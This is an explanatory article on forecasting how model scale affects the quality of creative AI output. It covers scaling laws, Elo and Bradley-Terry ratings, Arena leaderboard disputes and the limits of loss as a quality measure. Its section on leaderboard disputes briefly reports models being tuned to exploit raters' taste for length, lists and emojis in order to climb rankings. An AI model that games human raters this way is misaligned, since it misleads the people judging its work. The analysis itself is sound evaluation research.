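# Forecasting how scale changes the quality of creative and open-ended AI output

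## What is being forecast, and why is it harder than forecasting accuracy?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to a set of small models and use it to predict how a larger one will perform. This works well enough for a language model's error in predicting text that AI companies plan their largest training runs around it. It is less reliable for test questions with right answers. It is much less clear whether anything similar holds for a short story, a joke, a picture or an imitation of a novelist's prose, where the only measure is what people prefer.

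A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation is six operations per parameter per training token.

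Training on text prediction alone produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, such as the first line of a recipe. Companies then turn the base model into something like a chatbot through post-training, which is further training on instructions, people's preferences or rewards for correct answers.

Researchers measure how well a model predicts by testing it on text it wasn't trained on. For each token, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of these values over the whole text is the loss, or cross-entropy, measured in nats, and a lower loss means better prediction. The value is 0.69 nats for a token given a probability of one half, 4.6 for a token given 1 in 100, and zero for a token predicted with certainty.

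### The formula for loss

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next; the paper equates it with the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The two penalties add up to the reducible loss, which more scale could still remove.

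The same team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Its published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the parameter penalty is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083 nats per token. The data penalty is 410.7/2,517, or 0.163. Reducible loss is therefore about 0.25 nats per token, and total loss is about 1.94. Chinchilla assigns the true next token a geometric-mean probability of about 14%, while the ideal predictor would assign it about 18%. With ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, the formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.17 and a total loss of 1.86.

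In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later revised the constants by reconstructing 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure and refitting the formula. The original fit was off because the fitting software had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed, and because the printed exponents were rounded too coarsely. Here are both sets of constants, with what each gives for Chinchilla.

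| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Parameter penalty (nats per token) | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty (nats per token) | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Reducible loss (nats per token) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total loss (nats per token) | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The two fits nearly agree on total loss, which anyone with the model can measure. They differ by more than a third on reducible loss, which depends on an estimate of where the curve would eventually flatten out. This disagreement is a problem because people tend to use reducible loss when they want to relate loss to how human a text reads.

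Later work supports the formula's general shape. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice on how to divide a budget between parameters and tokens. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found errors of several percent where a model has far too many parameters for its data, or the reverse. They attribute these errors to simply adding the two penalties, which amounts to assuming that parameters and data act independently, so they raise the sum to a fitted power. This cut the error in forecasting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own set of training runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on a second set. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) made a short extrapolation, using models of 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters to forecast the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model throughout its training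 to within 0.5%.

### Forecasting answers that someone can mark

Most people want to know whether a model will solve a given problem and don't care about its loss for its own sake. Many problems have a ground truth, an answer that doesn't depend on who is grading. Forecasters have made real progress in predicting performance on these problems.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, went straight from training budget to test scores. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and scored the models on twelve standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. For models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, one simple formula described most of what they saw:

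−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers (corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests), C is training compute, and A and α are new constants, fitted separately for each benchmark. The team fitted them on runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times that much compute. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The error was half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

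Krajewski and colleagues also tried the more traditional two-stage method, which forecasts a loss-like quantity from compute and then accuracy from that quantity. Its forecasts had a relative error of more than 6%, against about 2% for the direct formula, even though the two-stage curves often fitted the smaller models better. They attributed the larger error to first-stage errors growing in the second stage.

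Many of those benchmarks only ask a model to choose among given options. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) looks at tasks where the model has to write out a solution, which is a little closer to writing a story. The paper measures pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Estimating it involves drawing more than k solutions, counting the correct ones, and calculating how often a random set of k would include at least one. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and two are correct. Of the 120 ways to pick three attempts, 56 contain no correct one, so the estimated pass-at-3 is 64/120, or about 53%.

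The team fitted a law much like the one for loss: the negative logarithm of the pass rate falls towards a floor as training compute rises, with constants that depend on k. They backtested it on Pythia, a public family of eight models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They set aside the model trained with the most compute and predicted its maths scores from the others. For both one attempt and a hundred, the forecasts became dependable once the fit included a model within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute, and the error then settled at around 10% of the quantity they were predicting. When the gap in compute was larger, the fits were unreliable. A second version of the law used the probability that a model assigns to a worked reference solution. Its forecasts were about as accurate, but on GSM8K its constants stayed stable even when the largest model in the fit had 100,000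 times less compute than the target.

None of this makes accuracy as predictable as loss. Schaeffer and colleagues tested only one family of models, on 128 problems from each of two maths benchmarks. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on ordinary web text alone, scores on code and maths fell to chance, so a curve holds only for the data mix it was fitted on. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that scores on some tasks rise steadily with scale, others level off and a few get worse, even though overall loss can follow a smooth curve. Researchers have also long disagreed about emergent abilities, which seem absent in small models and present in large ones. Still, a forecaster who keeps the training recipe fixed and does not extrapolate too far can often predict accuracy to within a few points.

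### Tasks with no answer key

Open-ended tasks have many acceptable outputs and no ground truth. A program can check that a sonnet about a lost dog has fourteen lines and, more or less, that it rhymes, but a poem can pass both checks and still be dreadful. A joke has even less to check, because it works if the audience laughs, and audiences differ. A pastiche, which is new text in the recognisable style of a particular author, has to be judged on both how faithful it is and how lively it is, because a page of imitation Jane Austen can succeed at one and fail at the other.

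Open-ended requests are also a large part of what people use chatbots for. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) classed about three-quarters of a set of short English queries from real GPT-4 conversations, some 26,000, as open-ended. Creative writing of some kind was the largest category, at 58%. They then had 25 people independently judge each of a set of responses and pairs of responses, and the judges often disagreed about which response in a pair was better.

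That disagreement changes what a forecast can predict. Pass-at-k requires a count of correct attempts, which is impossible for the sonnet until somebody decides what a pass is. The version of the law that held over the longest range needs a reference solution, which a sonnet doesn't have. Even the simple formula for accuracy assumes that scores approach 100% as compute grows without limit. Story quality has no equivalent upper limit, or at least none that anyone knows. Researchers can instead measure a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's output to another's, or an Elo rating, a score fitted to many such comparisons. Both depend on who the raters are and on what the rival model wrote.

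### Three links from scale to preference

A forecaster can use a training budget to predict whether readers will like the stories better only if three relationships hold. Scale has to predict loss. Loss has to predict properties of the output, such as whether the plot is coherent, whether the joke has a twist, or whether the sentences have the author's rhythm. Those properties have to predict what people prefer.

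Only the first link has a well-tested law. The second is harder to forecast because loss is an average over every token in a large and mixed body of text. The 0.07-nat gain that the formula predicted for ten times Chinchilla's compute might come from better recall of place names, better prediction of computer code, or keeping a character's motives consistent over thirty pages, and the average would be the same in each case. Loss also measures how well a model predicts text that people have already written, but to write a story the model has to build on its own previous sentences, usually after post-training has changed how it writes.

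Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, try to close part of this gap. They point out that the law forecasts only cross-entropy, so someone still has to say what a given cross-entropy means in practice. They suggest translating reducible loss into the amount of text a judge must read to confidently tell the model's writing from a human's, which grows as the reducible loss shrinks. This is probably the most direct translation available, but it depends on the number that moved by a third when the constants changed, and on a guess at how much slower human judges are than a perfect one (they roughly estimate about 10 to 290 times). It also doesn't establish the third link, because text that passes for human may be no better than average human text and, as Barnett and Besiroglu note, a model can play excellent Go in a way no human would.

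The third link has plenty of human ratings but no comparable law. Forecasters could skip the middle of the chain and fit preference directly against scale, as the Apple team did for accuracy. This may well work better, given how badly errors compounded across the team's two stages. It would require human ratings of a family of models that share one recipe and differ only in size, and the resulting curve would hold for those raters and prompts.

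### Which kind of scale?

"Scale" can mean at least five things: parameters, training data, pre-training compute (used to train the base model), post-training compute, and the compute a model uses when it answers. Two commercial chatbots usually differ in several of these.

Parameters and training data have separate effects in the loss formula, so a larger model can have a higher loss if it is trained on less data. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, had about the same compute budget as Chinchilla. With the original constants, the formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, so Gopher is worse at predicting text despite having four times as many parameters. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

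Pre-training compute also doesn't determine how good the finished model will be. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) stresses that models with similar training compute differ widely in reasoning and in following instructions. Post-training has its own scaling curves, with a different shape. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. They found that pass rates follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. A curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) closely matched the second half. The height of the plateau depended on the training recipe, and using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer was enough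 to raise it from 52% to 61%. These results come from problems with checkable answers, mostly maths, and even for such problems there are limits to how far ahead the curves can predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found such extrapolations highly reliable in maths up to about twice the compute, with more variation in coding and planning. For a story, the reward would have to come from somebody's taste or from a model of it.

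Computation at the time of answering includes the number of attempts, the k in pass-at-k. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more attempts make the curve steeper. On GSM8K, the exponent on training compute rose from about 0.12 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000. But pass-at-k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, and in practice that only helps when something can pick the right attempt. With 10,000 limericks, the gain depends on how well a reader or an automatic judge can choose among them.

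## How are human preferences turned into a number that can be extrapolated?

It is easier to say which of two limericks is funnier than to score either one out of ten, and it is very hard to get thousands of strangers to score by the same standard. So the model-ranking website described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) has users choose between two answers. These choices produce win rates, which are awkward to extrapolate because they depend on the opponent and can't go above 100% however much a model improves. Researchers therefore convert them into ratings, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952.

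### From votes to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model gives every competitor a positive number, s, called its strength. The probability that raters prefer model i to model j is

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

so a model with three times the strength of another wins three comparisons out of four. An Elo rating expresses the same strength on a logarithmic scale: R = 400 × log₁₀ s, plus any constant. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by s_i and substituting the ratings gives

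P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

A gap of 100 points means a win rate of 64%, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%, or ten-to-one odds.

Researchers can't observe the strengths directly, so they estimate them by maximum likelihood, choosing the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. They do this by minimising the average of −log P over all the votes, where P is the probability, given the ratings, that the observed winner would win. This average is the same cross-entropy loss used for language models, but calculated over votes instead of tokens.

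Take three invented models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, which write stories from the same prompts. Raters compare each pair 100 times.

| Comparison | Wins out of 100 | Elo gap from this pair alone | Wins predicted by the joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash over Birch | 60 | 70 | 58.9 |
| Birch over Cedar | 70 | 147 | 68.9 |
| Ash over Cedar | 75 | 191 | 76.1 |

The three results are slightly inconsistent. Adding the first two gaps puts Ash about 217 points above Cedar, but their direct comparison gives 191. The joint fit puts Ash between these, at 201, with Birch at 138 and Cedar set to zero. At these ratings each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number (135 for Ash, 110 for Birch and 55 for Cedar), which is a general property of the maximum-likelihood fit.

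Chess federations traditionally calculate Elo ratings differently, by moving each player's rating a little after every game. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the post that launched the website, used this method. It suits chess players, whose strength changes, but the result depends on the order of the games. The site switched to a Bradley–Terry fit in December 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), although many people still call the results Elo ratings. The researchers it describes found that Bradley–Terry could be accurate when every model had a similar number of comparisons, but that Glicko, a rating system from e-sports, was more consistent when the numbers were uneven.

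### Why a trend needs an anchor

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 to every rating changes no predicted win rate, so a rating of 1,500 means nothing by itself. In an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which released the website's ranking code, Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 1,124, but it had about 1,455 on the public leaderboard. The scores differ largely because the two scales have different zero points.

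If a researcher set the average rating to 1,000 every year, the average would stay at 1,000 even if every model's stories got better. Measuring a trend over time requires a competitor that doesn't change, which could be an old model that stays available or a fixed set of human-written stories. If the human stories are set at zero, a rating of +100 means raters prefer the model's story 64% of the time. The rating also depends on who wrote the human stories, since a model could score well above zero against amateur writers and well below it against Chekhov.

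An anchor also stops being useful once models are far ahead of it. A lead of 800 points means a 99.0% win rate and a lead of 1,000 means 99.7%, and a few hundred votes can't reliably separate the two. Long trends therefore depend on chains of comparisons between models of similar quality.

Raters can change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from the website, all on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes marking both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The increase also appeared within individual voters and remained after the team controlled for the prompts. But the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, which accounts for over 90% of the votes. It had fallen during 2023, on much thinner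 data. This is good evidence for extrapolating comparisons instead of scores. A forecaster who tracked only how often people rejected both answers would have seen almost no progress (19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end), even though an average model from the end of the period would have beaten one from the start about 78% of the time.

### What a straight line would mean

Suppose ratings rise in a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, C:

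R = a + b log₁₀ C

If Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, b. The odds that raters prefer the larger of two models equal the ratio of their compute raised to the power b/400, so a straight line in Elo corresponds to a power law in odds. If b is 100, raters prefer a model with 10 times the compute 64% of the time, 100 times the compute 76% of the time, and 1,000 times the compute 85% of the time. Against a fixed opponent that the model initially beats half the time, three successive tenfold increases therefore add 14, 12 and 9 percentage points to its win rate. The gains shrink because the win rate can't exceed 100%, even though Elo keeps rising by b points each time.

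The Bradley–Terry model does not guarantee that ratings follow such a line, so forecasters have to check this against data, as Anthropic did when it plotted Elo against model size.

A steady gain of 100 Elo points per tenfold increase in scale doesn't mean that readers' enjoyment grows by a steady amount, because Elo measures how consistently raters prefer one output to another, not how strongly. If two stories are identical except for a typo in one title, and every rater prefers the one without it, the win rate is 100% and the Elo gap is infinite, even if the typo barely matters to them.

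### How careless votes flatten the line

Some raters click at random, and others misread or get bored. Suppose one model is truly 400 points better than another, so that attentive raters prefer it 90.9% of the time, but 40% of votes are coin flips. The observed win rate is

0.6 × 90.9% + 0.4 × 50% = 74.5%

which converts to a gap of only about 187 points. In fact no gap could look larger than 241 points with this much noise, because even a perfect model would lose half of the random votes and finish with a win rate of 80%.

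The effect of this shrinkage on a trend depends on which models the raters compare. A true gap of 100 points shrinks to 59, and a gap of 400 shrinks by a larger fraction. If raters compare every model with the same weak anchor model, a straight trend will appear to level off, and the forecaster may wrongly conclude that scale has stopped helping. If they compare only neighbouring models 100 points apart, each step shrinks equally, so the trend stays straight but its slope is about 40% too low.

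Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students, acting as experts, to rejudge a random sample of the website's comparisons, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each. Ordinary users had preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the much smaller Llama 2 13B in 81% of cases, and the two experts preferred it in 87% and 89%. This widened the Elo gap from roughly 250 points to about 330 to 370. If the experts were right, the users' result could be explained by about 18% of votes being random. The team mostly blamed factual errors that users had missed, which isn't quite the same as random voting, and a short story gives an expert fewer facts to check.

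### How Arena collects and counts votes

LMSYS, a research group with roots at UC Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in April 2023. It later became a company called LMArena, which is now named Arena. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and then picks one, calls it a tie or marks both as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. Zheng and colleagues published the first leaderboard after a week, with nine models and about 4,700 votes.

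The method has changed a good deal since. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the company began removing votes from people whose choices look arbitrary in September 2025. It had already started discarding many repeats of very common prompts, about 10% of all votes. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats with a single model, a tenth of which it turns into comparisons. Voters in these chats tended to favour the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier part of the conversation had an advantage, so Arena added corrections for both effects to the fit. These changes are sensible, but they make long-term trends harder to interpret. Removing random voters, for example, would widen the gaps between models even if no model had changed.

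Arena's best-known correction is for style. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for the differences between two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. The difference in length is divided by the combined length, so a 20-token gap counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. Fitting the formula estimates how much each feature attracts votes in general, and each model's rating reflects its performance after those effects are removed. Length affected votes far more than formatting did. With the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

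Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational, and that whatever makes an answer longer may also make it better. This is a bigger problem for fiction than for most requests. A story may need its extra 500 words to make the ending work, and the correction would treat those words the same as padding. A forecaster has to decide whether to predict people's actual votes or the votes they would cast if the stories were equally long.

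On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 425 models on its creative-writing leaderboard, based on about 1.5 million votes. Claude Fable 5.2 was first with a rating of 1,525, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,521 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,518. The 4-point lead implies that voters would prefer the first model to the second about 50.6% of the time. The fifteenth-place model, rated 1,482, should beat the leader about 44% of the time, and Granite 4.1 8B, a small model rated 1,266, should beat it about 18% of the time. Newer models don't always rate higher. Claude Opus 4.6 was nine points ahead of Opus 4.7, although gaps this small may be noise, which is why Arena now publishes a range of plausible ranks beside each model's position.

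### Disputes over the ratings

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Arena of favouring a few large companies. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4, and that companies could publish their best result and withhold the others. This raises ratings even when all the variants are equally good, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies.

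LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any developer may test privately and that the rules have been public since March 2024. It estimates that private testing gives an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this shrinks to zero as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating gap is about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants will on average be rated a little over two standard errors too high. Eleven points corresponds to 1.6 percentage points of win rate. That hardly affects a trend that covers several hundred points, but it is more than enough to change which model ranks first in creative writing.

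Fresh votes don't remove the advantage if the chosen variant really appeals more to Arena's voters. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that the version the company released had no such tuning and ranked lower (also quoted in Willison, 2025). Such tuning is a more serious problem for forecasters than lucky scores, because post-training can move a model up or down the leaderboard without any change in scale.

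Singh and colleagues also objected to unequal access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the website's data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had together received less than a third. In their experiment, training on more Arena data raised a model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts with an automatic judge, so the result doesn't measure any gain in human votes. That objection is fair, but the experiment still makes it plausible that companies with more of the data can fit their models to the sort of prompts Arena's users write.

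Of the complaints about LMArena, the quiet removal of models matters most for long trends but has had less attention. Singh and colleagues found that the website had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models. A model removed early is never compared directly with later ones, so fewer comparisons connect one generation to the next. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly and has since given more weight to rare match-ups, but reweighting can't replace the missing votes.

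Critics also worry that the ratings reward persuasiveness, because voters may not check the answers they prefer. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Asking for separate ratings of accuracy and other qualities helped automatic judges but made no significant difference to crowd workers. *From Lists to Emojis* warns that models can exploit raters' preference for lists, bold text and emojis to climb the leaderboard. The operators have responded with more corrections. When LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for emotional tone and emojis, Grok-3 and Meta's experimental Llama 4 fell while Claude 3.7 rose.

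The error is harder to identify in fiction, since appealing to the reader is much of the point. The risk is that people vote before they have read very far. A model could then gain rating points for striking first paragraphs and lose very few for weak endings, so a forecast based on those votes would mostly predict how appealing the first paragraphs will be.

A single rating also mixes different kinds of preference. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou had GPT-4o infer the likely reasons behind 18,319 Arena votes and grouped those reasons into 21 categories. Clarity appeared in 48% of the votes, engagement in 11% and innovation in 5%. Engagement and innovation were more common in votes on writing and literature. They calculated a separate Elo rating from the votes in each category. GPT-4 ranked first overall but third for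 conciseness, where GPT-3.5 ranked first. PaLM 2, an older Google model, ranked sixth overall and fourteenth for conciseness.

The voters never gave these reasons, although a panel of 50 people mostly found the inferred reasons plausible. Still, the rankings differ enough to show that an overall rating depends on the mix of requests. If next year's users ask for more code and fewer poems, the ranking can change even if the models don't. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that requests shifted toward coding and away from creative writing in 2025. Arena's separate leaderboards for creative writing and other kinds of request partly address this problem, but people who make the same request can still want different things.

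### Can one scale serve everyone?

Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, make a more basic objection. They argue that any measure of quality reflects the people whose data went into it, and that larger datasets take in more communities. Those communities can have incompatible ideas of what good output is, not just different scores on a shared measure. They conclude that the risk of such conflict grows with the dataset, and that models may not be improving at all for some people even when the curve shows steady improvement.

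Diaz and Madaio's argument is conceptual, and they don't present a case in which larger models became worse for some community of readers. The steps about growing datasets are also less of a problem for a forecaster who keeps the same panel of raters as models get larger. But incompatible tastes could still distort a pooled rating. For example, there might be two communities of equal size, one that likes the ornate prose larger models write and one that prefers plain prose. If each tenfold increase in scale adds 200 points to the first community's ratings and takes 100 points off the second's, both trends are straight lines. The table shows the result when both communities compare each larger model with the same small one and a researcher pools their votes.

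| Scale relative to the small model | Wins, first community | Wins, second community | Pooled wins | Pooled Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 76% | 36% | 56% | 42 |
| 100 times | 91% | 24% | 57% | 52 |
| 1,000 times | 97% | 15% | 56% | 42 |
| 10,000 times | 99% | 9% | 54% | 28 |

The pooled rating rises and then falls, and it describes neither community. Someone who saw only the first two rows would forecast slow improvement for both. Fitting each community separately would give two accurate forecasts, one of improvement and one of decline.

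Preferences can also be circular. Suppose three equal groups of readers rank a comic, a sad and a frightening version of a story. The first group's order is comic, sad, frightening; the second's is sad, frightening, comic; and the third's is frightening, comic, sad. Two-thirds of readers then prefer comic to sad, two-thirds prefer sad to frightening, and two-thirds prefer frightening to comic. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three versions the same rating, so it predicts 50% for every pair instead of two-thirds.

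Researchers can look for this problem by comparing the fitted win rates with the observed ones. Zheng and colleagues did so for their first nine models and found that the ratings predicted the win rates relatively well. This is evidence against circular preferences but not against a divided community, because the average preferences of two opposed groups can still be consistent. Detecting a division requires information about who voted. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the conversations were in English. One documented split, between expert and lay readers of imitated prose, matters for literary work.

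If Diaz and Madaio are right, nobody can forecast how good a model's stories will be in general. It would still be possible to forecast how often a particular group of readers will prefer them to a particular set of human stories, given the same prompts and reading time. Similarly, an election forecast can predict how people will vote even if they disagree about what good government is. Either kind of forecast has to be fitted to the population whose choices it predicts, so one fitted to Arena's voters may poorly predict what a poetry magazine's subscribers would choose.

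## Does a lower prediction error mean better output?

Loss measures how well a model predicts human text, not how good its own stories are, so either could improve without the other. When researchers compared models that shared a training recipe, the two improved together, but there are good reasons not to rely on this when the recipe changes.

### Good predictions, bad output

The classic argument comes from *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015). The paper is about image models, but the argument applies equally to text.

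Take a good model, which gives a text x the probability p(x), and a useless one, which strings random tokens together and gives it the probability q(x). A third model combines them. At the start of each text it picks the good model 1% of the time and the useless one 99% of the time, so it gives x the probability

m(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

This can't be less than 0.01 p(x). Taking negative logarithms gives

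−ln m(x) ≤ −ln p(x) + ln 100

So the combined model's loss over a whole text exceeds the good model's by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however long the text is. For a story of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0046 nats per token, about a fifteenth of the gain that the scaling law predicts for ten times Chinchilla's compute. Yet 99 out of every 100 stories the combined model writes are gibberish. A difference of 4.6 nats is even easier to miss with images, because two models' scores on a picture of only 32 by 32 pixels can differ by thousands of nats.

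Conversely, a program can produce excellent output even if its loss is high. One example is a program that reprints a random story from a collection of 10,000 published ones. It gives every story outside the collection a probability of zero, so its loss on new stories is infinite.

The combined model is artificial, and it works much better with a prompt than without one. Theis and colleagues note that it could still fill in the missing part of an image, because the visible part is far more probable under the good model. A text prompt has the same effect. Suppose the good model gives each of the first three tokens of a prompt a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the useless model gives each 1 in 50,000. Each token multiplies the odds in favour of the good model by 50, so three tokens raise them from 1:99 to about 1,260:1, and the combined model will almost always continue sensibly. The argument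 proves that a low loss can't guarantee good output, but it doesn't show that this failure is likely in a chatbot, which always has a prompt.

Small, regular faults are a more realistic worry. If a model picks a random token one time in a hundred and otherwise predicts as well as before, its loss rises by at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token. But a 1,000-token story will contain about ten random tokens, and the model has to continue the story from each one.

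Scoring the model's own output instead of held-out text does not solve the problem. Researchers who study diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole passage at once, often measure how well an older model, usually GPT-2, predicts the passage. This score, called generative perplexity, is e raised to the power of the older model's loss, so lower is better. Franca and Tong (2026) show in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that predictable text scores well whether or not it is any good. They wrote a program that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order, starting with a comma, "the" and a full stop. Its output scored 19.6, slightly better than the 20.7 of a real diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. On a second collection of text, a similar program with 64 tokens scored 29.4, while real text scored 56.9.

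### When loss and ratings moved together

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of social-media conversation. The researchers trained versions that differed in size, architecture and length of training, and had crowd workers chat with them. The workers marked whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks. Each version's score was the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

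The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 (a loss of 2.32 nats) and scored 72%, compared with 86% for humans. Across the versions, a linear fit to perplexity explained 93% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.93). In a separate test with 1,477 fixed conversation openings, it explained 94%. The strength of the relationship surprised the researchers, because earlier automatic measures had correlated poorly with human ratings of dialogue. The team suggested that lowering perplexity might be enough for a chatbot to match the human score, but warned that the linear trend might not continue.

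The score measures only whether replies make sense and are specific, which are the basics of conversation. A bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time, though it did poorly on specificity. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure gives credit for humour or empathy.

Stability AI found a similar relationship in images while developing Stable Diffusion 3 (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*). The team trained models of several sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, to turn random noise into pictures. The loss was the error in predicting how to remove the noise, not cross-entropy. Loss on held-out images fell smoothly with model size and training time, and lower loss correlated strongly with higher human preference and better scores on automatic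 tests of whether a picture contained what the prompt requested. The team saw no levelling off in the improvement with scale, and a smaller experiment with video gave similar results.

Both teams compared models that shared a type of training data, an objective and a way of producing output. Among such models, more training and more parameters tend to improve many abilities at once, so loss is a good indicator of overall progress. Esser and colleagues didn't assume that this would hold more widely, so they used other measures to compare 61 training formulas before scaling up. The losses of different formulas aren't comparable and don't necessarily track image quality. Theis and colleagues had raised the same concern about a 2013 experiment in which image models with better likelihoods were also better at fooling people. Those models all had the same objective, and the correlation might have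 disappeared with a different set of models.

A forecaster can use loss to predict ratings within one model family, after checking the relationship on several of its models. Using loss to compare two companies' models is much riskier. If the companies split text into tokens differently, their models' losses per token aren't even in the same units.

### Changing the output without changing the loss

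A language model produces probabilities, and a separate procedure, called sampling or decoding, uses them to pick tokens. Changing this procedure can make the output much better or worse without changing the model's loss on held-out text.

The most familiar setting is the temperature, T. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a story has reached "The dragon opened its", and the model allows three possible next words.

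| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouth | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| eyes | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| umbrella | 2% | 10% | 19% |

A low temperature makes the story safer and duller, while a high one adds more unexpected details, such as a dragon with an umbrella, but also more nonsense. Another common method, top-k sampling, chooses only from the k most probable tokens, which removes most of the random tokens in the earlier example.

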